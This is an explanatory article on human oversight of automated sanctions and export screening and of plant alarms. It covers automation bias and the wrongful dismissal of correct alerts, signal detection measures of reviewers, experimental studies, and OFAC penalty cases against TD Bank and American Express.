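# Human oversight of automated compliance decisions and automation bias in the people who review them

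## What reviewers of automated compliance checks do and how they fail

In human oversight of automated compliance decisions, a person approves, monitors or later re-examines software's decisions about a company's legal and safety duties, such as whether an export may leave, whether a customer is under sanctions, or whether a plant is safe to keep running. The software ranges from a program that compares names with a government list to an AI agent, which uses an AI model to take actions in other systems as well as give advice. Reviewers fail either by accepting output that is wrong or by dismissing warnings that are right.

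### From alert to release

A US manufacturer might receive an order for industrial pumps from a trading company abroad. When a clerk enters the order, the manufacturer's software compares the parties to the transaction with government lists of people and companies subject to sanctions or export restrictions, a check called restricted-party screening. The trading company's director has almost the same name as someone on a sanctions list, so the software puts the order on hold and produces an alert, a signal that a transaction, person or process reading may need action.

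Somebody has to choose how closely names must match. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs sanctions for the US Treasury, offers a free search tool that scores each match by sound and spelling, with 100 meaning an exact match. Users can lower the minimum score they will accept, and OFAC declines to recommend a minimum.

A first-level reviewer now opens the alert. OFAC's *FAQ 5*, which the agency rewrote in September 2026, recommends first finding out which list produced the match, since different agencies keep different lists. The reviewer then compares everything in the list entry with everything the company knows about the director, including birth date, nationality, passport number and address. A shared surname with a different birth date points to coincidence. A shared address proves little on its own, because many businesses can register at one building. Many alerts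 are false positives, meaning that there is no true match. If the reviewer can reasonably establish this, they can clear the alert, which means deciding that it needs no action, and the order may proceed.

If the full name, birth date and country all match, the reviewer escalates the alert to a more senior or specialised colleague, who checks whether a licence or exemption covers the transaction. If neither does, the company must freeze the property if a sanctioned person has an interest in it, or otherwise reject the transaction. Either way, it must report to OFAC within 10 business days.

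Earlier versions of this guidance told companies that found several similarities to phone OFAC's hotline. The new text states that OFAC does not confirm matches or false positives, which leaves the judgment to the company. OFAC still posts an older answer that is hard to reconcile with this change. *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* (2015) calls human intervention "critical" when software flags the wrong people and recommends talking to OFAC before blocking on an inexact match.

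In its *Export Compliance Guidelines*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers most US export controls, recommends screening when an order arrives and again before export. BIS advises that every employee should be able to put a questionable order on hold, and that written guidance should specify who has the authority to release it. It also warns against putting the sales department in charge of compliance. The hold works as an approval gate, a point in a process that software cannot pass until an authorised person agrees.

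Some warning signs that a reviewer should notice are not on any list. BIS's *Know your customer guidance* gives the example of a customer who orders 120-volt equipment for a country that runs on 220 volts. The exporter must inquire about such a "red flag" even if the screening result is clean. If the inquiry does not explain it, the exporter should drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS, for instance in a licence application.

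In the control room of a chemical plant, a high-level alarm ("alarm" is the control-room word for an alert) sounds because a switch near the top of a tank has tripped, but the ordinary level gauge still shows room in the tank. The operator has to work out which instrument is faulty, and can carry on, call a supervisor or stop the inflow. The export reviewer's pumps are already in their safe state in the warehouse, meaning the feared harm cannot occur, whereas the tank keeps filling while the operator thinks. Many plants therefore add a safety instrumented system, made up of sensors, logic and valves separate from normal control, that brings the process to its safe state automatically. Staff can deliberately disable such a safety function, usually for a limited time, which engineers call a bypass.

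### What the rules forbid

The hold on the pumps is based on two bodies of US law, export controls and sanctions. Export controls govern goods, software and technology. Under BIS's *Part 736*, a company may export without a licence unless the regulations require one, which depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what, and whether the company is supporting something like a weapons project by financing or forwarding. The ten general prohibitions include shipping to embargoed places without a licence and proceeding with a transaction while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Sanctions govern dealings with particular people, governments and places. According to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), US persons generally may not deal with anyone on its main list, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked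 Persons List, and must freeze such people's property. The same applies to a company in which blocked persons together own 50 percent or more, even if the company itself is not listed. BIS issued its own rule on affiliates of listed entities in September 2025, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps it suspended through January 10, 2027. Civil liability for sanctions violations can be strict, meaning OFAC may fine a company that neither knew nor had reason to know that it was breaking the rules. The maximum fine for each violation of the main sanctions statute was $377,700 in January 2025.

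### Where the person stands

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. This definition covers quite different jobs, and one useful way to distinguish them is by what happens if the person does nothing.

The export reviewer approves each decision, so if the reviewer goes home early, the pumps stay in the warehouse. The delay grows with the number of alerts, which puts pressure on the reviewer to clear them quickly.

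The control-room operator monitors the system and can intervene. According to *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), such a person may be able to take over manual control, overwrite a wrong output, or stop the system and call in others. The process continues unless someone intervenes, so this arrangement depends on someone noticing a problem in time.

An auditor who reviews samples or totals afterwards cannot stop the shipment in question, but may see a pattern that no single alert contains, such as one reviewer clearing every alert for a year. Gaube and colleagues call work on such aggregate data "systemic oversight". Their "real-time" oversight includes both the approver and the monitor, but the two are worth distinguishing because only the approver holds up the process by default.

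In all three jobs, the person needs to know when to act and have the power to do so. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. A reviewer who can only approve the system's decisions is in that position.

### Automation bias and wrongful dismissal

Automation bias, a term the EU's AI Act also uses, is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) gives the usual division into two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a machine's wrong output. For example, the software scores the pump buyer as a strong match, and the reviewer freezes the payment although the birth dates differ by thirty years. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. This is easy to do under OFAC's 50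 percent rule, which extends sanctions to unlisted companies that are at least half owned by blocked persons. A program that only compares names will produce no alert for such a company, and a reviewer who treats the absence of an alert as clearance will ship to it.

Psychologists attribute much of automation bias to attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when their workload is heavy.

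Wrongful dismissal is when a reviewer rejects a correct alert. For example, a tank operator might wrongly decide that the high-level switch is faulty because it tripped for no reason twice last week. Human-factors researchers call the wider pattern of relying too little on machines "disuse", and *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause it.

The two failures can occur in one decision. For example, screening software may flag a true match, and an AI agent that sorts the alerts may recommend clearing the alert. A reviewer who does so commits an error of commission by following the agent and also wrongly dismisses the screening software's alert.

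### Ten true alerts in ten thousand

Suppose a company's software produces 10,000 alerts, of which 10 are true. The base rate, or share of alerts that are true, is 0.1 percent. A reviewer who clears every alert without reading it is right 99.9 percent of the time but misses all 10 true alerts. At 100 alerts a day, a true one appears about once every ten working days. Even conscientious reviewers will find that clearing an alert is nearly always correct, and they may not be told when it was wrong.

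Accuracy is therefore close to useless as a measure of this work. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from background noise, replaces it with two measures. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell true alerts from false ones. The threshold, or criterion, is how much evidence the reviewer wants before escalating. Let H be the share of true alerts that the reviewer escalates, and F the share of false alerts that the reviewer escalates needlessly. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas for people who check AI-assisted work:

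sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. (In medicine, "sensitivity" means H alone.) A reviewer who escalates nine of the ten true alerts and 5 percent of the false ones has z(H) = 1.28 and z(F) = −1.64, so d′ is about 2.9 and c is about 0.2. In the last three rows of the table, d′ stays at that value and only the threshold changes.

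| Reviewer | True alerts caught, of 10 | False alerts escalated, of 9,990 | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears everything | 0 | 0 | 99.9% |
| High threshold | about 6 | about 50 | 99.5% |
| Middle threshold | 9 | about 500 | 95.0% |
| Low threshold | nearly 10 | about 2,000 | 80.0% |

The reviewer who does no work has the highest accuracy in the table. The reviewer with the middle threshold catches nine of the ten true alerts but sends senior colleagues about 55 false alerts for every true one, so those colleagues also face a base-rate problem.

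Real reviewers see so few true alerts that H will often be exactly 0 or 1, which makes z infinite. A standard fix adds one half to each count of escalations and one to each total. But because false alerts so outnumber true ones, this fix gives a respectable d′ of about 2.2 to a reviewer who clears every alert without looking. A company can measure its reviewers better by planting a fair number of known true cases among the ordinary alerts.

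The threshold for escalating an alert depends on the base rate and the cost of each kind of mistake. The odds against any one alert being true are 999 to 1. To keep expected cost down, a reviewer should escalate when the details on the screen are more than R times as probable for a true match as for a false one, where R is 999 times the cost of a needless escalation divided by the cost of a miss. If an escalation takes $50 of staff time and a miss costs the maximum penalty of $377,700, R is 0.13, and the reviewer should escalate unless the details are at least seven and a half times as probable for a false match as for a true one. If the company expects most violations to go unnoticed and puts the average cost of a miss at a hundredth of that penalty, R rises to 13, and the reviewer should clear the alert unless the evidence for a match is strong. The threshold rises only because the company's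 estimate of enforcement has changed, since the shipment is equally illegal in both cases.

Like the reviewer, the screening software has a sensitivity and a threshold. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) models a comparable pair, a person and an automated module that each classify something as a legitimate target or as noise, with their own sensitivities and thresholds. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that the best reviewer should then use two thresholds, requiring less evidence when the machine has alerted and more when it has not. Some deference to the machine is therefore correct, and how much depends on how reliable the machine is. But a recommendation can move the reviewer's threshold whether or not the change is justified. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes how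 a system's "match" changes what an analyst accepts as sufficient evidence.

### Why the remedies differ

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same method to the advice itself. When a person's first answer differs from the machine's, switching to the machine's answer counts as a hit if that answer is correct and a false alarm if it is wrong. Automation bias shows up as too many false alarms, and wrongful dismissal as too few hits. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical of the machine lowers both numbers, so it protects them against wrong outputs but also makes them more likely to dismiss correct alerts.

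So a company has to know which failure it has. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that having people decide before they see the machine's recommendation helps against automation bias. That does little for a reviewer whose first guess, after a thousand false positives, is that the next alert is another one. Wrongful dismissal calls for fewer false positives and better customer data, so that reviewers have a birth date to compare. A company can also require a second person to agree before anyone clears an alert with several matching details. Raising the minimum match score for an alert is a poor substitute, since it also removes alerts on misspelled names of people who are on the list.

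The way reviewers are scored also affects how they review. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* observes that a test which counts only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. If a compliance department counts only the alerts closed per hour, it encourages reviewers to be less suspicious.

Wrongly dismissing an alert can also affect later orders. Winston & Strawn's *guidance on false hit lists as a compliance tool* (2015), a law firm's note for clients, describes screening programs that suppress future alerts on a name once somebody has marked it as a false hit. If the reviewer of the pump order wrongly dismissed the alert, the same buyer's next order may not raise one, and the clerk who ships it will make an error of omission.

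## Experiments on people who check machine output

Companies seldom learn how many of their reviewers' decisions were wrong. Experimenters can measure this because they choose in advance which of the machine's outputs will be false, then count how many people notice. Most of these experiments study automation bias. They are less useful for studying the wrongful dismissal of correct alerts, because the machines in them are right far more often than sanctions-screening software is.

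### Simulated cockpits and control rooms

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment, which compared people on a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what is evidently the same experiment. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching several gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and displayed the correct response. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

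The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six (41 percent), compared with 0.18 (3 percent) for students without it. On six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges or map, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Nearly a quarter of them followed it all six times.

In the experiment Skitka and colleagues reported in 1999, students with an automated aid averaged 88.7 correct responses over all 100 events, against 83.7 for students without one. The unaided group did better on the events the aid missed, and the paper emphasised this result. Total accuracy therefore does not show that omission errors rose more than tenfold with the aid.

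Professional pilots make the same kind of mistake. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment with a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist recommended shutting down the healthy engine, and three quarters of the pilots did so even though cockpit indicators contradicted the checklist. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made that error.

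Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), psychologists in Berlin, used a simulation closer to plant operation. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, engineering students supervised a spacecraft's life-support system, in which valves leaked or blocked and sensors failed. An aid raised alarms, diagnosed each fault and proposed a repair. To check a diagnosis, a student had to click on a tank, flow meter or graph, which then showed its reading for ten seconds. The software used these clicks to record what each student had looked at.

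All 23 students included in the results were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, half of them also experienced two faults for which the aid raised no alarm. The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults, and the aid first failed to raise an alarm at the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80 percent missed that fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the two groups did about equally well, since by then everyone had seen it fail. The first difference is large, but the percentages are rough because each group had only about ten people.

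The same training did not protect students against wrong diagnoses. The aid named the wrong cause for the last fault, and 74 percent of the students ordered the wrong repair, with no difference between the groups. Students who caught the error had checked 89 percent of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49 percent for those who missed it. Bahner and colleagues also summarise a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper with the opposite training. Students who had seen false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely when no alarm was showing.

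People seem to learn to distrust an automated system one function at a time. If this carries over to export screening, an analyst who has seen the software wrongly flag hundreds of customers may be quick to doubt its matches but never consider that it might miss a customer it should have flagged.

### Looking without seeing

In the 2008 experiment, a fifth of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to refute it. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) investigated this in *Misuse of automation*, with 88 engineering students and a newer version of the simulation. They stopped the program as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had just looked at.

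Eleven students had accepted the aid's output. Six of them had skipped some of the checks. The other five had opened all the necessary readings, but four of these seemed to have little or no awareness of what the readings showed. The fifth apparently saw the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call this "strong" automation bias, which they regard as deference to the machine. Their "weak" form is failing to consult the evidence at all, which they compare to negligence. The four students who opened the readings but seemed not to take them in fit neither category well.

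People's own accounts of how they checked are not very reliable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, found that professional pilots tended to "remember" cues they expected but that had not been there. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), 18 clinical experts labelled passages of text with software that sometimes filled in all the labels beforehand. When it did, the experts still corrected wrong labels but showed less initiative in marking passages the software had missed. In exit surveys, they described themselves as thorough and did not mention any change.

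This is a problem for compliance departments, which often rely on records of review. A log can prove that an analyst opened the customer's passport and the sanctions entry, but not that the analyst compared the birth dates. The analyst's sincere recollection of comparing them adds little evidence.

### Checking extracted figures

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a task much closer to document review. They asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to verify figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Each person saw ten tables, one at a time, each with a statement about it, for example that a company emitted 533 tonnes in a certain category in 2020. They could accept the figure or mark it as incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves, imitating errors that language models had made on such tables.

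Beck and colleagues varied three things at random. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Some participants had to type in the correct figure when they rejected one, while others only had to reject it. Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus if they finished among the most accurate tenth. The researchers then measured performance on the remaining seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

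The typing requirement made people reject fewer figures, both wrong and correct. Beck and colleagues stress that people accepted more wrong figures. Accuracy was 68 percent with the requirement and 66 percent without it, and the difference disappeared in a model that adjusted for participants' characteristics. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have raised people's threshold for rejecting a figure without making them worse at distinguishing correct figures from wrong ones.

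Many compliance systems could easily reproduce the effect, for instance by letting a reviewer clear an alert with one click but requiring a written case to escalate it. If reviewers respond as these workers did, they will escalate fewer false alerts but also fewer true ones, which is a bad tradeoff when a single miss can mean an illegal shipment. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the output and another correct it, so that objecting creates no extra work for the person judging.

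The quality of the first three figures made no difference to later performance, although Beck and colleagues had expected early impressions to last. The procedure they describe includes no feedback on those early answers, so participants who overlooked the errors had no reason to change their opinion of the AI. In the Berlin experiment, by contrast, the trainer told students how many faults they had detected. The bonus also had no meaningful effect, but it was small and only one person in ten could win it.

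Participants caught only 31 percent of the errors that they could recognise only by applying the reporting rules, even though a summary of those rules was at the bottom of every screen. They caught 82 percent of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. In one table the AI's figure was right, but participants had to know an accounting distinction to see this, and only 21 percent of answers were correct. Vigilance doesn't make up for not knowing a rule, so an export reviewer who has never heard of the 50 percent ownership rule would miss errors for the same reason.

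Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic traits did. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those more favourable to AI accepted more wrong figures, while sceptics rejected more correct ones but were more accurate overall. The study did not assign attitudes at random, so other differences between the groups may explain this result. The mix of tables also favoured the sceptics, since more than half of the figures that counted were wrong. If the machine made only one error in a hundred, rejecting correct figures would reduce the sceptics' accuracy more.

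### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

Unlike the studies above, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) isolates the effect of believing that an output comes from a machine. The experiment kept the error constant and changed its label. In it, 1,339 Greek schoolteachers saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI system. They also saw a list of which of the five answers were correct. For some teachers, four were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the given mark was harsh. For others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the given mark was lenient. Each teacher then entered their own mark.

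When the given mark was harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for the teachers' subject, county and background, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22 percent of the 1.39-point distance. When the given mark was lenient, the averages were 1.93 for the colleague and 1.81 for the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimate for lenient marks is too imprecise to rule out an effect of similar size to the one for harsh marks.

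The label had less effect than the mark itself. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been three points off. Even though the answers were already marked right or wrong, teachers corrected only about half of that error when the mark was harsh, and less when it was lenient, regardless of who had supposedly given it. Psychologists call this anchoring, where people start from the number in front of them and adjust too little.

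Goulas and colleagues attribute the extra deference to the teachers' belief that the AI was competent, which in their analysis accounts for 73 percent of the effect. This explanation is shaky because they asked about competence only after the teachers had marked the work, and on average the teachers rated the human colleague as more able than the AI in both the harsh and the lenient case. The effect was also larger among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, but these differences are uncertain.

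A harsh mark is a little like software identifying a customer as a match, and a lenient mark is like a recommendation to clear. If the analogy holds, reviewers would defer more readily to software when it identifies a match than when it recommends clearing the customer, but other research suggests the opposite.

### Findings that recur

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments published between 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. Eleven of the experiments concerned healthcare, and most of the others concerned defence, public administration, finance or hiring. Because the tasks differ so much, the review compares findings without computing an average effect.

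Wrong advice regularly leads people to make errors they would not have made without it. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI that suggested a risk category. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 percent to 46 percent among the most experienced. Romeo and Conti conclude that professional experience is the most reliable protection, but on these figures it is partial at best.

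People who doubt an AI's advice may still follow it. In a 2021 study by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice lower when they believed it came from an AI, but relied on it anyway. Horowitz and Kahn had 9,000 people identify aircraft with an AI's help available. Those who knew little about AI in general tended to reject the help, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and only the most knowledgeable struck a reasonable balance.

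A machine's omissions are harder to catch than its false reports. Matzen and colleagues found that participants in visual searches had more trouble noticing a target the AI had missed than recognizing a false alarm. The clinicians who failed to add missing passages fit the same pattern. An alert directs a reviewer's attention to a particular customer, but when the system misses a case, the reviewer has no indication of which customer to check.

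Three of the reviewed studies found no general tendency to defer. Participants, including 124 police officers in one study and 114 people making mental health diagnoses in another, accepted advice that matched what they already thought and resisted advice that did not. Romeo and Conti reply that this cannot explain why radiologists follow advice they say they distrust. Both patterns may be real, but the difference matters for compliance work. A reviewer who has seen many false positives expects the next alert to be false. If reviewers accept the advice they already agree with, this one will accept an AI agent's recommendation to clear the alert and resist a recommendation to escalate it. The teachers' marks suggest the opposite, and neither experiment can settle the question because neither used reviewers with such a history.

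### Deciding first

Several remedies are meant to make people form their own judgment. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which 199 people chose substitute ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. Compared with only giving people explanations, these measures reduced reliance on wrong suggestions and did no harm when the suggestions were right. However, participants found them more demanding and preferred the less effective versions. Agudo and colleagues similarly found that people judging a defendant's guilt agreed with wrong AI assessments more often if they saw them before making their own judgment.

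Asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's advice can make their decisions worse when the machine is more accurate than they are. Cabitza and colleagues tested radiologists and cardiologists and found that seeing the AI's advice first improved diagnostic accuracy overall, although it also made doctors more likely to follow wrong advice. Doctors who decided first sometimes stuck to their own mistakes. If the AI's advice then matched their decision, they could trust it too much later.

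Deciding first also takes time on every case, though it changes nothing in the great majority of them. Companies may be tempted to recover that time by rushing the final decision, which would undo much of the benefit. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, people with less time for their final decision moved closer to the AI's suggestion, even though they had looked at the problem beforehand. A company could limit the extra time by hiding the machine's recommendation only on alerts where a mistake would be serious.

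### Explanations

Explanations tend to make people more comfortable with a system without making them better at spotting its errors. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave 92 radiologists heatmaps showing which parts of a mammogram had influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas. Naiseh and colleagues tried several types of explanation with people screening chemotherapy prescriptions, and none significantly helped them detect wrong recommendations.

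Vasconcelos and colleagues studied 731 people solving mazes and found that explanations did reduce overreliance when they made a hard task much easier to check. This suggests judging explanations in screening software by how much easier they make it to check a match. Displaying the customer's birth date beside the one on the sanctions list saves the reviewer work and exposes a mismatch, while a statement that the match is high-confidence gives the reviewer nothing to verify.

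### Accountability, colleagues and instructions

Making people answerable for results is probably what managers try first, but the evidence for it is disappointing. Mosier and colleagues told some of the professional pilots in their study that they would be accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who reported feeling accountable of their own accord did check the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful pilots. Kupfer and colleagues studied 93 people selecting job candidates. Emphasising responsibility did not lead them to check more either, but telling them that the system could make errors did.

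Adding a second person did not help either in Skitka's follow-up experiment with 144 students. Some students flew the simulated aircraft alone and others flew with a co-pilot who shared the monitoring, and the pairs made as many errors of omission and commission as the individuals. The co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve and watched the same screen, so the result may not apply to two reviewers who decide separately. But it casts doubt on the common arrangement in which a busy colleague countersigns what someone else has already approved.

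The same experiment tested instructions. Neither displaying the word "Verify" beside each recommendation nor telling students that they must verify had any effect. Explaining automation bias, including its two kinds of error and how to avoid them, did help. Students who received this explanation followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 after the usual instructions. The result is somewhat encouraging because EU law on human oversight also calls for awareness of the bias. But the informed students still followed 43 percent of the wrong recommendations, and they were no better at noticing events that the aid had missed.

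### Training on failures and planted errors

Of all forms of training, letting people see the machine fail has the best-measured effect. In the 2010 Berlin experiment, half of the students were given a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. At the end, 4.5 percent of them followed another wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4 percent of the others. In the two groups that worked longest, students who had seen the early failure checked 97 percent of the relevant readings, and the others checked 92 percent. The extra checking did not measurably increase the time they took.

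How long the protection lasts is less clear. Reichenbach and colleagues showed some students five correct diagnoses before the final failure and others twenty. After five, none of the 22 students with an early failure made the error, compared with six of the 22 without one. After twenty, two students with an early failure and three without one made it. The groups are too small to show that the benefit faded, but the results give little support for relying on a single training session at the start of a job. All the students had also been told to cross-check, so the early failure added protection that the warning alone had not provided.

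Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded from earlier research that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The Berlin results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate". They also imply that a company should show reviewers each kind of failure they need to catch. These failures are missed matches as well as false ones for screening software, and wrong reasons for clearing an alert for an AI agent.

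Planted errors could supply that experience during ordinary work. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers inserted errors into an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. Experts who checked the assessments caught 44 percent of the errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct outputs. Those rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1, compared with 2.9 for the reviewer in the earlier example of 10,000 alerts. The experts caught 40 percent of the errors in which the AI had overlooked something and 51 percent of those in which it had reported something that was not there.

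The experts also changed their own ratings about as rarely after correct outputs (17 percent of the time) as after planted errors (21 percent). Spotting a bad output evidently does not guarantee a better decision. A compliance department that plants test cases should therefore score what happened to the order, since a reviewer can write a sceptical comment and still release the goods. The experiment measured how many errors people caught, not whether planting errors makes them more careful. The early failure in Berlin comes closest to testing that, and its effect came from people discovering that the aid had been wrong, so planted cases without quick feedback would probably teach reviewers much less.

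### Students and online workers as stand-ins for staff

The direction of the main effect holds up well outside student samples. Pilots, radiologists and teachers, some with decades of experience, all gave too much weight to wrong machine output. The size of the effect does not generalize across settings. Even among engineering students using the same simulation, the share who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from about a fifth to three quarters, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for an export desk.

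Trained staff could check machine output better or worse than volunteers do. They know the rules, which would remove many of the mistakes that online workers made on the emissions tables, and they can lose their jobs over an error. But they do the work for years, while the longest of these simulations lasted a few hours. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that their ten-table task was probably too short to reveal fatigue.

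None of the studies listed in Romeo and Conti's review tested sanctions or export analysts or plant operators. The closest participants are perhaps the police officers and the volunteers who managed simulated drones. The Berlin students ran a process-control system, but they had learned it within days and no real plant depended on them.

The experiments differ most from compliance work in how often the machine is right. Skitka's automated aid announced 94 percent of events, and its recommendations were correct about as often. Where only one sanctions alert in a thousand is true, reviewers learn from experience to expect alerts to be false. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, argued that designers often cause false alarms by ignoring the base rate when they set an alarm's sensitivity. An experiment on wrongly dismissed alerts would have to give professional reviewers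 thousands of ordinary alerts over weeks, with a few known true ones among them. Most of what is known about real reviewers who dismissed correct alerts comes from penalty cases, which seldom show how many similar alerts the same people handled correctly.

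## US penalties where alerts were dismissed or screening came too late

When OFAC settles a sanctions case, it publishes a short release explaining what went wrong and how it calculated the payment. It calls the conduct "apparent violations" because the company settles before any formal ruling. These releases describe professional reviewers at work, which the experiments could not do, but they cover only the failures that someone discovered.

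### Five alerts on one customer

TD Bank's US arm settled two matters in December 2021, one of which involved an unusually clear example of a wrongly dismissed alert. According to OFAC (2021), Esperanza Caridad Maradiaga Lopez had been on the main sanctions list since September 2013 under a programme aimed at drug traffickers. In February 2016 she opened two joint accounts at a branch near Miami. TD Bank's records left out "Caridad", but the screening software still matched her first name, last name and birth date, and raised an alert the day after she opened the accounts.

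The first reviewer cleared this alert, citing "no match on full name DOB and geographical location", although the birth date did match. The reviewer may have misread it, or may have meant that the three details did not all match, which was true because the middle name was missing. Even then, the reviewer should have escalated the alert, because TD Bank's procedures required escalation whenever the first name, the last name and any one other detail matched.

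The software raised four more high-confidence alerts over the next four years, and reviewers dismissed three of them for similar reasons. In February 2020 a reviewer recognised the fifth alert as a true match. TD Bank then blocked the accounts, four years late, and reported the matter to OFAC.

OFAC does not say whether the later reviewers could see the earlier decisions. If they could, they may have anchored on them, as the Greek teachers did on someone else's mark. Otherwise, either several people misunderstood the same rule in the same way or one person misunderstood it repeatedly. OFAC also does not report how many false positives these reviewers handled, so readers cannot tell from the release whether a long run of them had led the reviewers to expect another.

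TD Bank caught the match only because its software kept flagging Lopez. If the bank had put her on a false-hit list in 2016, which would have suppressed later alerts on her name, the fifth reviewer would probably never have received one. Companies keep these lists because a customer who shares a name with a drug trafficker would otherwise set off the same alert at every rescreening. A safer list would record the detail that ruled the customer out, such as a different birth date, and would drop the entry whenever the customer's record or the sanctions entry changed. A reviewer would have struggled to supply such a detail for Lopez, because a missing middle name does not rule out a match.

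OFAC counted three things against TD Bank: the four wrong decisions, the bank's size and the $35,514 in transactions it had allowed. In the bank's favour, no manager appeared to have known, and OFAC would probably have licensed the transactions if anyone had applied. TD Bank had also reported the problem itself, cooperated and rewritten its instructions, which now set out the order in which to check and escalate an alert and give examples of what counts as a match when a middle name is missing or a spelling varies. The bank paid $9,766 for this matter.

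### A second review that one analyst could skip

American Express had a stricter rule, which required a second person to review every high-confidence alert. In May 2018 OFAC added to its list a man who held a supplementary card on somebody else's account. A few days later, the company's software produced a high-confidence alert after matching his name, birth date and Venezuelan national ID number, which should be unique to one person (OFAC, 2022). The first analyst closed the alert anyway, and nobody did the second review.

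The analyst's decision was at fault, but so was the system, which evidently let the analyst close the alert without a second person's approval. A second review is meant to catch the first reviewer's mistakes, but here it happened only if the first reviewer passed the alert on.

Another analyst found the connection on June 26, while investigating a media alert for American Express's anti-money-laundering team. Between the listing and the account's closure in July, the company processed 214 transactions worth $155,189. OFAC treated the company's size and the benefit to the account as aggravating factors but, unlike in the TD Bank case, did not list the reviewer's error as a separate one. It gave credit for cooperation and new controls, and the company paid $430,500.

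The most useful of those controls enforces the second review automatically and notifies compliance managers if anyone closes a high-confidence alert without one. TD Bank mostly explained its rule better, while American Express also changed what a single reviewer could do. American Express's approach looks stronger, because instructions to verify had little effect on Skitka's students, but it still depends on the second reviewer examining the evidence afresh.

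An earlier American Express case, which OFAC described in 2020, involved a worse design. A foreign bank applied for a travel card on behalf of a person on the sanctions list. The screening program declined the application several times, but the bank kept resubmitting it until the program timed out, which triggered an automatic approval. The program then sent the application for manual review, where an analyst wrongly decided that the applicant was not the listed person. Even a correct decision would have come after the approval. When a check fails to finish, the application should stay on hold.

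### Blocks that other departments removed

Both banks also reversed their own correct decisions. After TD Bank blocked Lopez's accounts, its Fraud Unit, unaware of the reason for the block, credited one of them, which reopened it. Staff noticed and closed it again a few days later.

At American Express, the employee who suspended the account on June 27 did not record sanctions as the reason. The accountholder phoned about it the next day, and a customer care employee lifted the suspension. The anti-money-laundering team caught this a day later and ordered a new suspension, but the staff who applied it entered the wrong code. Seven more transactions went through after the first suspension ended.

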